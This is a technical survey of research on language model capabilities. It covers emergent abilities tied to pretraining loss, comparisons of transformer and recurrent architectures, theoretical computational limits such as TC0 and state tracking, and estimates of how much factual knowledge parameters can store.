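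The researchers plotted scores on twelve tests against loss, and the points for models of different sizes fell on the same curves. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one trained briefly if their losses were equal. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and factual questions, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, which were MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. None of the 28 smaller models did clearly better than chance on any of these four.

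The question format does not seem to be the cause. RACE, one of the eight tests that improve smoothly, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples, but it gives the model a passage that contains the answer. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tests are harder. They tried continuous measures only on the two exams, MMLU and C-Eval, so the evidence is weaker for the two sets of word problems, where exact-match scoring of the final answer could still account for some of the flat stretch.

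Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. A threshold in size then follows from the scaling law and depends on the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants can illustrate this, although they come from other text and do not describe Du's models. For a target loss of 2.2, they give these sizes:

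| Training tokens | Parameters needed for a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8.9 billion |
| 300 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 3 trillion | 0.8 billion |

One loss threshold can thus produce size thresholds that differ by a factor of eleven, even when the architecture stays the same. Du and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which LLaMA-13B, a transformer from Meta, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. They credit more training tokens and better filtering of the text.

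The threshold of 2.2 is specific to these experiments because loss per token depends on the tokenizer and the text. A tokenizer with longer tokens gives a higher loss for the same quality of prediction, and text that is easier to predict gives a lower one. Du and colleagues also compared LLaMA's published scores with its losses and found that most of its sizes fell on one curve, but LLaMA has nearly the same architecture as their own models. They state that they did not consider fundamentally different designs, so their results don't show whether equal loss would still mean equal ability in a new architecture.

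### Whether architecture changes what comes with a given loss

A better architecture could reach the same loss threshold with fewer parameters or less compute. It could also allow the ability to appear at a higher loss. To tell these apart, researchers would need to train two architectures on the same text with the same tokenizer and record the loss at which each gains the ability.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, came close to this comparison. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and fitted a curve that relates a model's loss on general text to its loss on test questions:

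L_test = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. If two designs lie on the same curve and have equal loss on text, they also have equal loss on the test. The researchers changed one factor at a time and looked for a shift in the curve. Changing the training text shifted it a great deal. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a modern recurrent design, hardly shifted it. Changing the model size or the optimizer settings also had little effect.

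They also compared individual pairs of models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. ARC-Easy, in the last two columns, is a set of school science questions.

| Training text | Loss on that text (both designs) | Average test loss, Mamba | Average test loss, Llama | ARC-Easy loss, Mamba | ARC-Easy loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 | 5.27 | 5.73 |
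| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 | 6.07 | 5.96 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 | 6.34 | 6.25 |

The two designs have close average scores. The gap can be larger on single tests, such as ARC-Easy after training on FineWeb-Edu, but which design scores higher depends on the training text.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found similar agreement over the course of training. They trained a transformer and two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, each with 130 to 169 million parameters. All three were trained on the same passages in the same order, and the researchers repeated this with six different random starting points. Early in training, every model's predictions mostly reflected how common each word is. Later they came to reflect which words tend to follow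 the previous word, then the previous two, and so on. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

Both studies support the view that architecture mainly changes how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, but neither tested a threshold directly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, and their curve fitted equally well on a test where Mamba never beat guessing. Michaelov and colleagues examined words within single sentences, using three-way comparisons of small models trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Neither study had much chance of capturing tasks that depend on distant text, where attention and a fixed-size memory should differ most. Mayilvahanan and colleagues consider it unlikely that other architectures would change the result, but two or three designs are too few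 to establish that.

Average loss can also hide a large difference in one skill. Suppose one token in a thousand requires a certain skill, and one design gives those tokens a probability of 90% while another gives them 10%. The loss on those tokens differs by 2.2, but the average loss over all text differs by only about 0.002, which would be too small to notice in most comparisons.

Models with equal loss can differ in ability. In Tay and colleagues' comparison of ten architectures, three models with a loss of 1.61 had very different scores on language understanding. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed that this can happen even within one architecture. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss and train models almost to that point. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's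 internal representations to measure how much usable information these contained. Larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three kinds of text.

In another experiment, they trained a 235-million-parameter transformer with an additional objective designed to spoil its representations without affecting its loss. They also tested a theoretical model whose representations contain only the correct probabilities. Both tasks involved recovering hidden parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

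| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, training meant to spoil its representations | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of probabilities has the best possible loss but the worst results. So what a model learns about sentence structure depends on how it makes its predictions as well as on how good they are. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters shift slightly. Many parameter settings give the same loss, and randomness in training tends to push a model toward the flatter ones, whose representations are more useful. Larger networks contain flatter solutions than small ones.

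Du and colleagues, who tested models with prompts alone, object that Liu's finding applies only near the lowest possible loss, which large language models are far from reaching, and only to models that receive further training on the task. The objection is fair for what Liu measured, but the experiments still disprove the general assumption that loss determines ability, and any calculation of minimum size from a scaling law relies on that assumption. They do not show that a new architecture would be better at equal loss, since the transformers differed only in size and training. To support that claim, Liu and colleagues cite other work, including an experiment in which ALBERT, a transformer that reuses the same layer, handled an artificial reasoning task better than BERT.

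Mainstream designs trained on the same text seem to have similar average abilities when they reach similar loss. When one of them lowers the size at which an ability appears, it most likely does so by reaching the necessary loss with fewer parameters. Comparing losses would not be enough for designs that severely restrict attention, as in Tay's experiments, or for skills that affect few tokens.

### A threshold as a probability of success

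Almost every graph of a threshold shows one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same runs many times with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, some models could handle the longer sums and others failed almost completely, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Someone with only one run per size would probably have seen that jump, although other seeds gave a smooth curve with the same data and settings.

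Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish two thresholds. The first, the minimum capacity, is the smallest size at which any runs succeed. Success appeared suddenly, at three layers when they varied depth and at two parallel attention operations per layer when they varied width. The second threshold, the size at which most runs succeed, was larger. Shape mattered as well as size. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Even 200 runs cannot fix the minimum exactly, because a size with no successes in 200 runs could still have a success rate of up to about 1.5%.

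The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so the grouping is not a product of exact-match scoring.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and reset the last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained 80 such versions on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the 500-million-parameter model scored near 0% because they did not produce a valid option. At 10%, they split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently with the 10% mixture, so tripling the model's size had much the same effect on the chance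 of success as adding more relevant data. The versions' losses on MMLU also fell into separate groups, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so training loss alone seems a poor guide to which versions had relearned the skill.

These experiments involved small models or a partial relearning of skills, and the failures on MMLU were largely failures to follow the format. The experiments do not show how much luck matters in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports random timing in ordinary language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, and links it to when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs.

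When chance affects whether a model acquires a skill, a single run of each architecture is very weak evidence for comparing them. Suppose that two designs each have a 50% chance of acquiring a skill at a given size. In a quarter of such comparisons, the new design will succeed and the old one will fail, so the new design will seem to have lowered the threshold. Researchers would need about 40 runs of each design to reliably detect a real improvement in the success rate from 30% to 60%. Doubling the chance of success at that size would be valuable, but it would leave the minimum capacity unchanged. Researchers can claim a lower minimum only if the new design succeeds at least occasionally at a size where many runs of the old one have all failed.

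## 2020–2025: what an architecture cannot compute at any size

Researchers usually prove an architectural limit by taking a model of any fixed size, assuming it has the best possible weights, and making the input longer. Such a proof shows that every model of that architecture, however large, makes mistakes on some inputs beyond a certain length. That length can differ between models, so a larger model may still handle every input it receives in practice.

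### The first proofs: parity and brackets

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019; journal version 2020) gave early proofs of this kind for transformers. Hahn studied two simple tasks. One is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The other is checking that brackets open and close in the right order. Parity comes up in language when negations are nested, because an even number of them cancels out.

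Hahn's strongest result concerns hard attention, in which each attention operation picks only the token with the highest score. He showed that setting a small share of the bits in a particular way can draw all the attention to a few positions. The output then depends on a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. Flipping any other bit changes the parity but not the output, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong. It can avoid this only if the number of layers, or of attention operations per layer, keeps growing with the length of the input.

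Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens. A single bit has little effect on the average in a long string, and Hahn showed that the model's confidence in its answer falls toward 50% as the string gets longer. But the answer can still be correct when confidence is low. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a soft-attention transformer that recognizes parity perfectly. They also used layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a layer's numbers, to bring its confidence as close to certainty as they liked. The limit on parity therefore came from the assumption of hard attention.

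### TC0 and the cost of working in parallel

Later proofs compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns several bits into one. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length.

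TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth is the same at every input length and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of that length. These circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least *k* of their inputs are 1. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is in TC0. For each odd number *k*, two gates check whether at least *k* and at most *k* bits are 1, and a third combines their results. A final gate outputs 1 if any of these pairs of checks succeeded. This takes three steps for a string of any length.

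NC1 circuits can have a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length, so each doubling of the input adds a constant number of steps. However, each gate takes at most two inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe NC1 contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering without writing intermediate steps, can solve only problems in TC0, a class defined by threshold circuits of fixed depth. Each layer multiplies, divides and adds up one term per token, and threshold circuits can do each of these operations in a fixed number of steps. A stack of 30 or 100 layers therefore still has a fixed depth. Widening the layers adds gates but no steps, so the result holds at any width.

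The proof assumes that each number inside the model has a bit length proportional to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to identify any token's position (11 bits for the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could read) but not to store a long text in a few numbers. The result has held under many variations of these assumptions. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought place them inside TC0.

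Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which made large transformers practical, and they conjecture that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### Five cups

State tracking is an example of a task that a fixed depth rules out. Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, moves the ball to position 5. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 3, so counting how often each swap occurred is not enough to locate the ball.

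A recurrent network can solve this easily in principle. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so the network needs just seven bits of memory to hold the current one, which it updates after each swap. A transformer could apply one swap per layer, but it would run out of layers. It could do better by merging neighboring swaps into single rearrangements, then merging those in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds still grows without limit, though slowly, from three for eight swaps to ten for about a thousand and twenty for about a million.

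A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s makes it unlikely that a cleverer method could use a fixed number of rounds. By the theorem, a very simple translation can turn any problem in NC1 into a problem about rearranging five objects. If TC0 circuits could follow the five cups through sequences of any length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can follow the cups through sequences of any length. The argument does not apply to four cups, because a fixed series of counting steps is enough to follow them.

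Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found the same problem inside more ordinary tasks: working out a chess position from moves that give only the starting and ending squares, following Python code that swaps the values of variables, and keeping track of people trading coins. The chess task may be easier if the notation also names the piece.

### Looking up one fact to find another

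Another group of proofs is based on how much information a layer can pass on. If a prompt lists people's fathers and birthdays, finding the birthday of Chopin's father takes two lookups, because the second depends on the result of the first. Mathematicians call this function composition.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't reliably look up a birthday in a long list if it must also work out whose birthday to find. The token that produces the answer collects information from the list before that person has been identified, so it would have to retrieve the whole list. With *H* attention operations, each returning *d* numbers and one scaling number at *p* bits apiece, the layer can retrieve at most *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. A list that assigns one of *n* values to each of *n* people takes *n* log₂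 *n* bits to write down. If that exceeds the layer's limit, two different lists must produce the same retrieved bits, and the layer will answer some question about one of them wrongly.

For example, a layer with 32 attention operations, 128 numbers each and 16-bit precision can carry 66,048 bits. The proof applies to it once the list has more than about 5,300 people. On random lists of 10,000 people, the layer gets at least 17% of the questions wrong. A wider layer can handle a longer list, so the minimum size grows with the task. Adding a second layer removes the problem because it can use the first layer's output. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the bound to single layers of state-space models, a family of recurrent designs that includes Mamba.

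In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the idea to any fixed number of layers without relying on an unproven conjecture. Their task chains *L* lookups, and the prompt begins with the function needed last. A left-to-right transformer with *L* layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length. With one more layer, a tiny width is enough. An encoder, where tokens can also attend to later ones, needs only about log *L* layers. So the direction of attention can greatly change the required depth, at least on prompts in this order.

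The theorem applies to real models only for prompts far longer than any in use. It requires *Hdp* ≤ *n*^(1/16^*L*), where *n* is now the number of tokens in the prompt. For the example layer, *Hdp* is 65,536, so *n* would have to be at least 65,536¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ tokens. With two such layers, the minimum *n* has over 1,200 digits. The result shows that adding depth can help more than adding any practical amount of width, but it can't explain why an existing model fails on an existing prompt.

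### Memory of a fixed size

A recurrent network with *b* bits of memory can reproduce at most 2^*b* different texts correctly. Its memory can be in at most 2^*b* states, and once it has read a text, its output depends only on that state. If two different texts leave it in the same state, it produces the same output for both, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

The network fails on almost all strings that are even slightly too long for its memory. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so a 1,000-bit memory can hold 212. There are so many 220-letter strings that the network can reproduce fewer than one in ten billion of them. This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so adding parameters doesn't help unless the memory grows too. Chain of thought doesn't help either, because the network can't write out information it has already lost. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid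 DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* proves this for a task that combines the parity of a string of *n* bits with the value of one of them. A purely recurrent model of the kind it studies needs at least *n* − 1 bits of memory, even with unlimited intermediate steps after the prompt.

A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, showed that two layers are enough to copy a long random string. The model finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that came next. Its number of parameters has to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length. Its memory has to grow in proportion to the length, but the counting argument shows that any model that reads the text once needs nearly as much. The argument therefore sets a minimum working memory for copying in any such model, but not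 a minimum number of parameters.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. They also trained an LSTM on this task, but the largest they could train successfully had about 40 million parameters. In addition, they tested Pythia transformers and Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters that other groups had trained on ordinary text.

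| Test | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to copy up to 300 letters | Learned it | Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples; the LSTM did not learn it |
| Copying up to 1,000 letters after training on up to 50 | Accuracy fell gradually, or stayed almost perfect with a suitable encoding of positions | Accuracy fell to zero almost immediately beyond 50 |
| Finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries | The 410-million-parameter Pythia beat every Mamba model | The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba did worse than the smallest Pythia |

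The phone-book result is the most relevant to minimum scale. A transformer did better than a Mamba model with about seven times as many parameters, even though Mamba models generally had a slightly lower loss than Pythia transformers of the same size trained on the same text. Models with equal loss mostly have equal average scores, as the comparisons of Llama and Mamba showed, but they can differ in how well they recall information from a long text.

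The counting proof doesn't explain this failure. Seventy ten-digit phone numbers contain only about 2,300 bits, while even a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000. Jelassi and colleagues note that the large Mamba models had enough room for the texts they failed to copy, so the problem was how they had learned to use their memory. In another test, the question came before the text instead of after it, so the recurrent models could ignore everything irrelevant to the question. They perfectly handled texts longer than those they had trained on.

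### Recurrent networks that cannot track the cups

Since a recurrent network updates its memory one token at a time, it seems well suited to state tracking. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that this isn't true of S4 and Mamba, two well-known state-space models. Both update their memory *h* by a rule of this form:

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i

Here *x* is the new token's representation, and *A* is a matrix that transforms the old memory. After many tokens, the memory depends on the product of all the *A* matrices. In S4, *A* is the same for every token, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, *A* varies with the token but only rescales each number in the memory separately, so the order of the rescalings doesn't change their combined effect. TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product, so S4 and Mamba have the same limit as transformers on the five cups, again assuming that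 TC0 ≠ NC1.

Older recurrent networks avoid the limit by applying a nonlinear function after every update, but this makes them hard to train in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proposed letting the token determine the whole matrix *A*, which can then mix the numbers in the memory. The products of these matrices now depend on their order, and parallel hardware can still compute them in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

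A small change to an architecture can affect what it can compute. DeltaNet, a later recurrent design, multiplies its memory by a matrix of the form *I* − *c* **kk**ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix and the vector **k** depends on the token. If the memory holds two numbers and **k** = (1, −1)/√2, the update with *c* = 1 replaces both numbers with their average and loses the difference between them, while the update with *c* = 2 swaps them. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues let *c* range up to 2 for this reason and added attention layers for recall.

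In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tested the theory on three problems, each with 60 possible states. The first was rearranging five objects, using only rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The second also depended on order but was easy enough for TC0 circuits, and the third was addition modulo 60. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the smallest number of layers that gave over 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network and their modified state-space model each needed one layer at every length tested. On the two problems where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

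### More steps or more layers

A transformer can get around its fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps. In the cup problem, it writes down the new arrangement after every swap and reads it back before the next one, so each step requires only a simple update. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a given number of steps adds to what a transformer can compute on an input of *n* tokens. Their positive results assume a slightly modified form of layer normalization and an idealized form of attention.

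| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | At most the problems solvable with a memory of about log *n* bits; no known example where the steps help |
| About *n* | The five cups, and any other task that requires tracking a fixed number of states |
| About *n*² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
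| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of *n* |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that a transformer that writes *T* steps can simulate any circuit with *T* gates. Writing the steps can take a lot of computation, since a thousand swaps require about a thousand passes through the whole network. Some tasks also have a proven minimum number of steps. Peng and colleagues showed that to follow long chains of lookups in a list of *n* items, a single attention layer needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as √(*n*/*Hdp*).

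Alternatively, the number of layers can grow with the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that depth proportional to log *n* is enough to find out whether a route exists between two points in a network. The method goes through a fixed pair of calculations again and again, and the number of repetitions grows only with log *n*. A transformer with *d* layers can handle any network of up to 2^((*d*−20)/2) points:

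| Layers | Points in the network |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64 |
| 40 | 1,024 |
| 60 | About 1 million |
| 80 | About 1.1 billion |

Adding two layers doubles the size of the input network that the model can handle. Looped models can supply this depth without more parameters by running the same layers repeatedly. Solving the problem with much less depth may be hard. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) connects transformers to a standard model of parallel computing. In that model, every known method for the same kind of problem needs about log *n* rounds when each machine has limited memory, and researchers conjecture that no method can do better.

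### What the limits mean for real inputs

A large enough model can overcome any of these limits if its inputs have a fixed maximum length. In practice, an architectural limit therefore appears as a minimum model size that rises with the length of the task. A transformer needs only a constant number of extra layers each time the sequence of swaps doubles in length, whereas a recurrent network needs twice the memory each time the text it has to reproduce doubles. But modern memories are large, and a single recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 8.8 million bits, enough in principle for over 500,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

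The proofs therefore shouldn't be the first explanation for a failure on a short task. No model in Wei and colleagues' 2022 survey did better than chance on BIG-Bench's questions about people swapping objects, but those questions involve only a few swaps, and a transformer with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for them.

The limits on state tracking also depend on a conjecture. Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0, so a fixed-depth method for the five cups could still exist. In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested using transformers to look for evidence. If a transformer learned a problem thought to lie outside TC0 and generalized perfectly to harder cases, that would hint that the problem is in TC0. The counting argument for recurrent networks and the composition bounds don't need a conjecture like this. Most of the proofs also concern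 perfect accuracy on every input, and a model can be useful without it.

### Solutions that training does not find

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them. The easier of the two order-dependent problems in the 2024 experiments is in TC0, yet transformers still needed more layers for longer sequences. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether no fixed-depth transformer can solve it or training just fails to find the solution. Chiang and Cholak found a clearer case in the trivial task of deciding whether a string begins with a 1. A transformer can express the solution, but before a small design change, the ones they trained could fail on strings longer than those in training.

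A model may be able to express far more functions than it can learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies an idealized transformer that works the same way at every length. In this model, all the information the second half of an input needs from the first fits into a number of bits proportional to log *N*, where *N* is the length of each half. That is too few bits to check whether two arbitrary halves are identical. Jelassi and colleagues' best copying model had a weakness that fits this result. It copied random strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly, but its accuracy began to fall when a string contained the same run of five or more tokens twice, because the run no longer identified a single place to continue from.

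Whether a model learns a solution that its architecture can compute can also depend on its training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that transformers can learn a general method for deciding whether two points in a network are connected, but only from the right data. If a model fails for lack of such data, researchers may be able to lower the minimum scale by changing the data instead of the architecture.

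## 2024–2026: parameters needed to store facts

Factual knowledge is the clearest candidate for a capability that requires a minimum number of parameters under any architecture. A model can use a general method to compute a sum that wasn't in its training data, but it can't derive the year a particular chess club was founded. Unless the prompt includes that year, the model's parameters have to store it.

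The floor follows from the same counting argument as the limit on recurrent memory, with parameters in place of memory. If each of *n* facts could take any of *V* equally likely values, there are *V*^*n* possible sets of facts, so the parameters must occupy at least *n* log₂ *V* bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year, which takes about 9 bits if there are 500 possible years.

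The argument applies only to the part of a fact that the model cannot predict from what else it has learned. For example, a person's place of work adds no bits if their employer determines it. A designer who knew all the facts in advance could write them into the program, but they would then take up space there instead of in the parameters.

### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how close trained transformers come to this minimum. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. These details, together with the choice of pronoun, contain 47.6 bits per person. They then turned the details into short biographies, drawing each sentence from 50 templates, so that the same facts appeared in many wordings.

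Ordinary training loss covers both the facts and the phrasing around them, so Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the loss on names and values. With 200 possible birth cities, a model that has learned nothing gives the right one a probability of 1/200 and scores 0 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 scores log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 50% scores 6.6. They added up these bits for all the people, plus a few more each for learning which names exist, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

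The main experiments used versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. With only 100 exposures per fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Most of this knowledge was usable. After training on questions about half the people, the models could answer questions about the other half. Only models at the limit of their capacity lost much accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

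Changing the architecture had little effect after 1,000 exposures. LLaMA and Mistral, two newer transformer designs, also stored about 2 bits per parameter. So did a version of GPT-2 without feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts. With only 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, and removing its feed-forward layers cut its capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Architecture therefore affected how quickly the models learned facts more than how many they could hold. But all these designs are transformers, so the experiments don't show that a very different network would have the same limit.

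The training data mattered much more. In one test, seven-eighths of the text described so many different people that the model could not learn about them. Its capacity for the useful facts in the other eighth, which it still saw 100 times each, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before each useful biography reduced the drop to a factor of 2. A model trained on ordinary web pages may therefore store far less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter, and better data could improve that without changing the architecture.

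### Why another estimate gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the capacity of similar transformers at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits, making 704 bits per sequence. They then calculated how many bits the trained model saved when it was used to compress the sequences. As they added sequences to the training data, the total saving grew and then levelled off, and they took that maximum as the model's capacity.

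The 3.6-bit figure measures raw storage of exact sequences, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model can recall from a name. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a model can devote all its capacity to memorizing them. The biography models also had to learn the sentence templates, which the 2-bit figure doesn't count, and to connect each fact with a person across many wordings. The 3.6-bit figure is therefore better read as an estimate of the parameters' total storage capacity, and the 2-bit figure as an estimate of how much usable knowledge they can hold.

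When Morris and colleagues trained the models on real text instead, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With text beyond that point, they retained less about individual passages and learned more about general patterns. A language model trained on trillions of tokens thus uses its parameters for more than storing facts.

### A billion facts

Take a billion facts of 30 bits each, where 30 bits are enough to pick out one of about a billion possible values. They contain 30 billion bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 15 billion parameters to store them. Other assumptions give quite different sizes:

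| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 15 billion |
| 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 30 billion |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounding each parameter to 4 bits | 0.7 | 43 billion |
| Raw storage of random tokens | 3.6 | 8.3 billion |
| Perfect use of 8-bit parameters | 8 | 3.75 billion |

The 3.75 billion figure is the only strict minimum, and it applies only to 8-bit parameters. The other figures are based on how well transformers have stored information so far. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models lost almost no knowledge when their parameters were rounded to 8 bits after training, which leaves room for at most a fourfold improvement at that precision. Greater precision raises the theoretical limit but may not help much in practice. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, going from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83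 bits per parameter.

Learning the facts also takes compute. If each mention of a fact takes ten tokens, showing the model a billion facts 1,000 times each takes 10 trillion tokens. Training a dense model with 15 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than it took to train Chinchilla. A new architecture could reduce this compute far more than it could reduce the storage, because answering a question about one fact doesn't require the parameters that hold all the others.

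### Using only some of the parameters

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only one or a few of them. All the experts count toward the total parameters, but only the ones a token passes through add to the computation for that token.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version of GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer, which used 8.8% of its parameters on each token. Counting all parameters, the dense model stored 1.3 times as much per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5 times as much after 100. If the first figure holds at larger sizes, a 32-expert model would need 19.5 billion parameters to store the billion facts, instead of 15 billion. But it would use only 1.7 billion of them per token, so training it would take about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a ninth as much as training the dense model.

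Published models show the same pattern. Li tested 41 mixture-of-experts models on questions of varying obscurity. Total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in their scores, compared with 41% for parameters used per token.

Extra experts help much less with reasoning than with memorization. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) added experts while keeping the number of parameters used per token fixed. Memorization kept improving, while reasoning levelled off. They also proved that no number of experts of a certain width can solve some graph problems that a slightly wider dense model can solve easily.

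### Trainable memory layers

Memory layers separate storage from computation more completely. A memory layer holds a large table of keys and values, all of which are parameters learned in training. For each token, the model produces a query, finds the few keys that match it best, and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Comparing the query with every key would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) avoids this by splitting the query in half and building each full key from two half-keys. A table of about a million entries then needs only 1,024 half-keys for each half of the query.

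In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced some feed-forward layers in transformers with such tables. The scores below are from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The mixture-of-experts and memory models used about as much computation per token as the 373-million-parameter dense model.

| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 373 million | 17.7 |
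| Mixture of experts | 1.83 billion | 19.9 |
| Memory layers | 1.43 billion | 28.1 |
| Larger dense model | 720 million | 24.9 |

The memory model beat a dense model that needed about twice as much computation, but the memory model had twice as many total parameters. It also did much better than the mixture of experts. That comparison may slightly overstate the memory model's advantage, because the mixture of experts used a different rule for choosing experts in testing than in training.

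With the largest memory table, which held 128 billion parameters, a 1.3-billion-parameter model came close to Llama 7B on factual questions. It used about a tenth of the training compute and half as many training tokens, but its total size was about 18 times that of Llama 7B. Memory layers greatly reduced the compute needed to reach this level of knowledge, but they stored much less of it per parameter.

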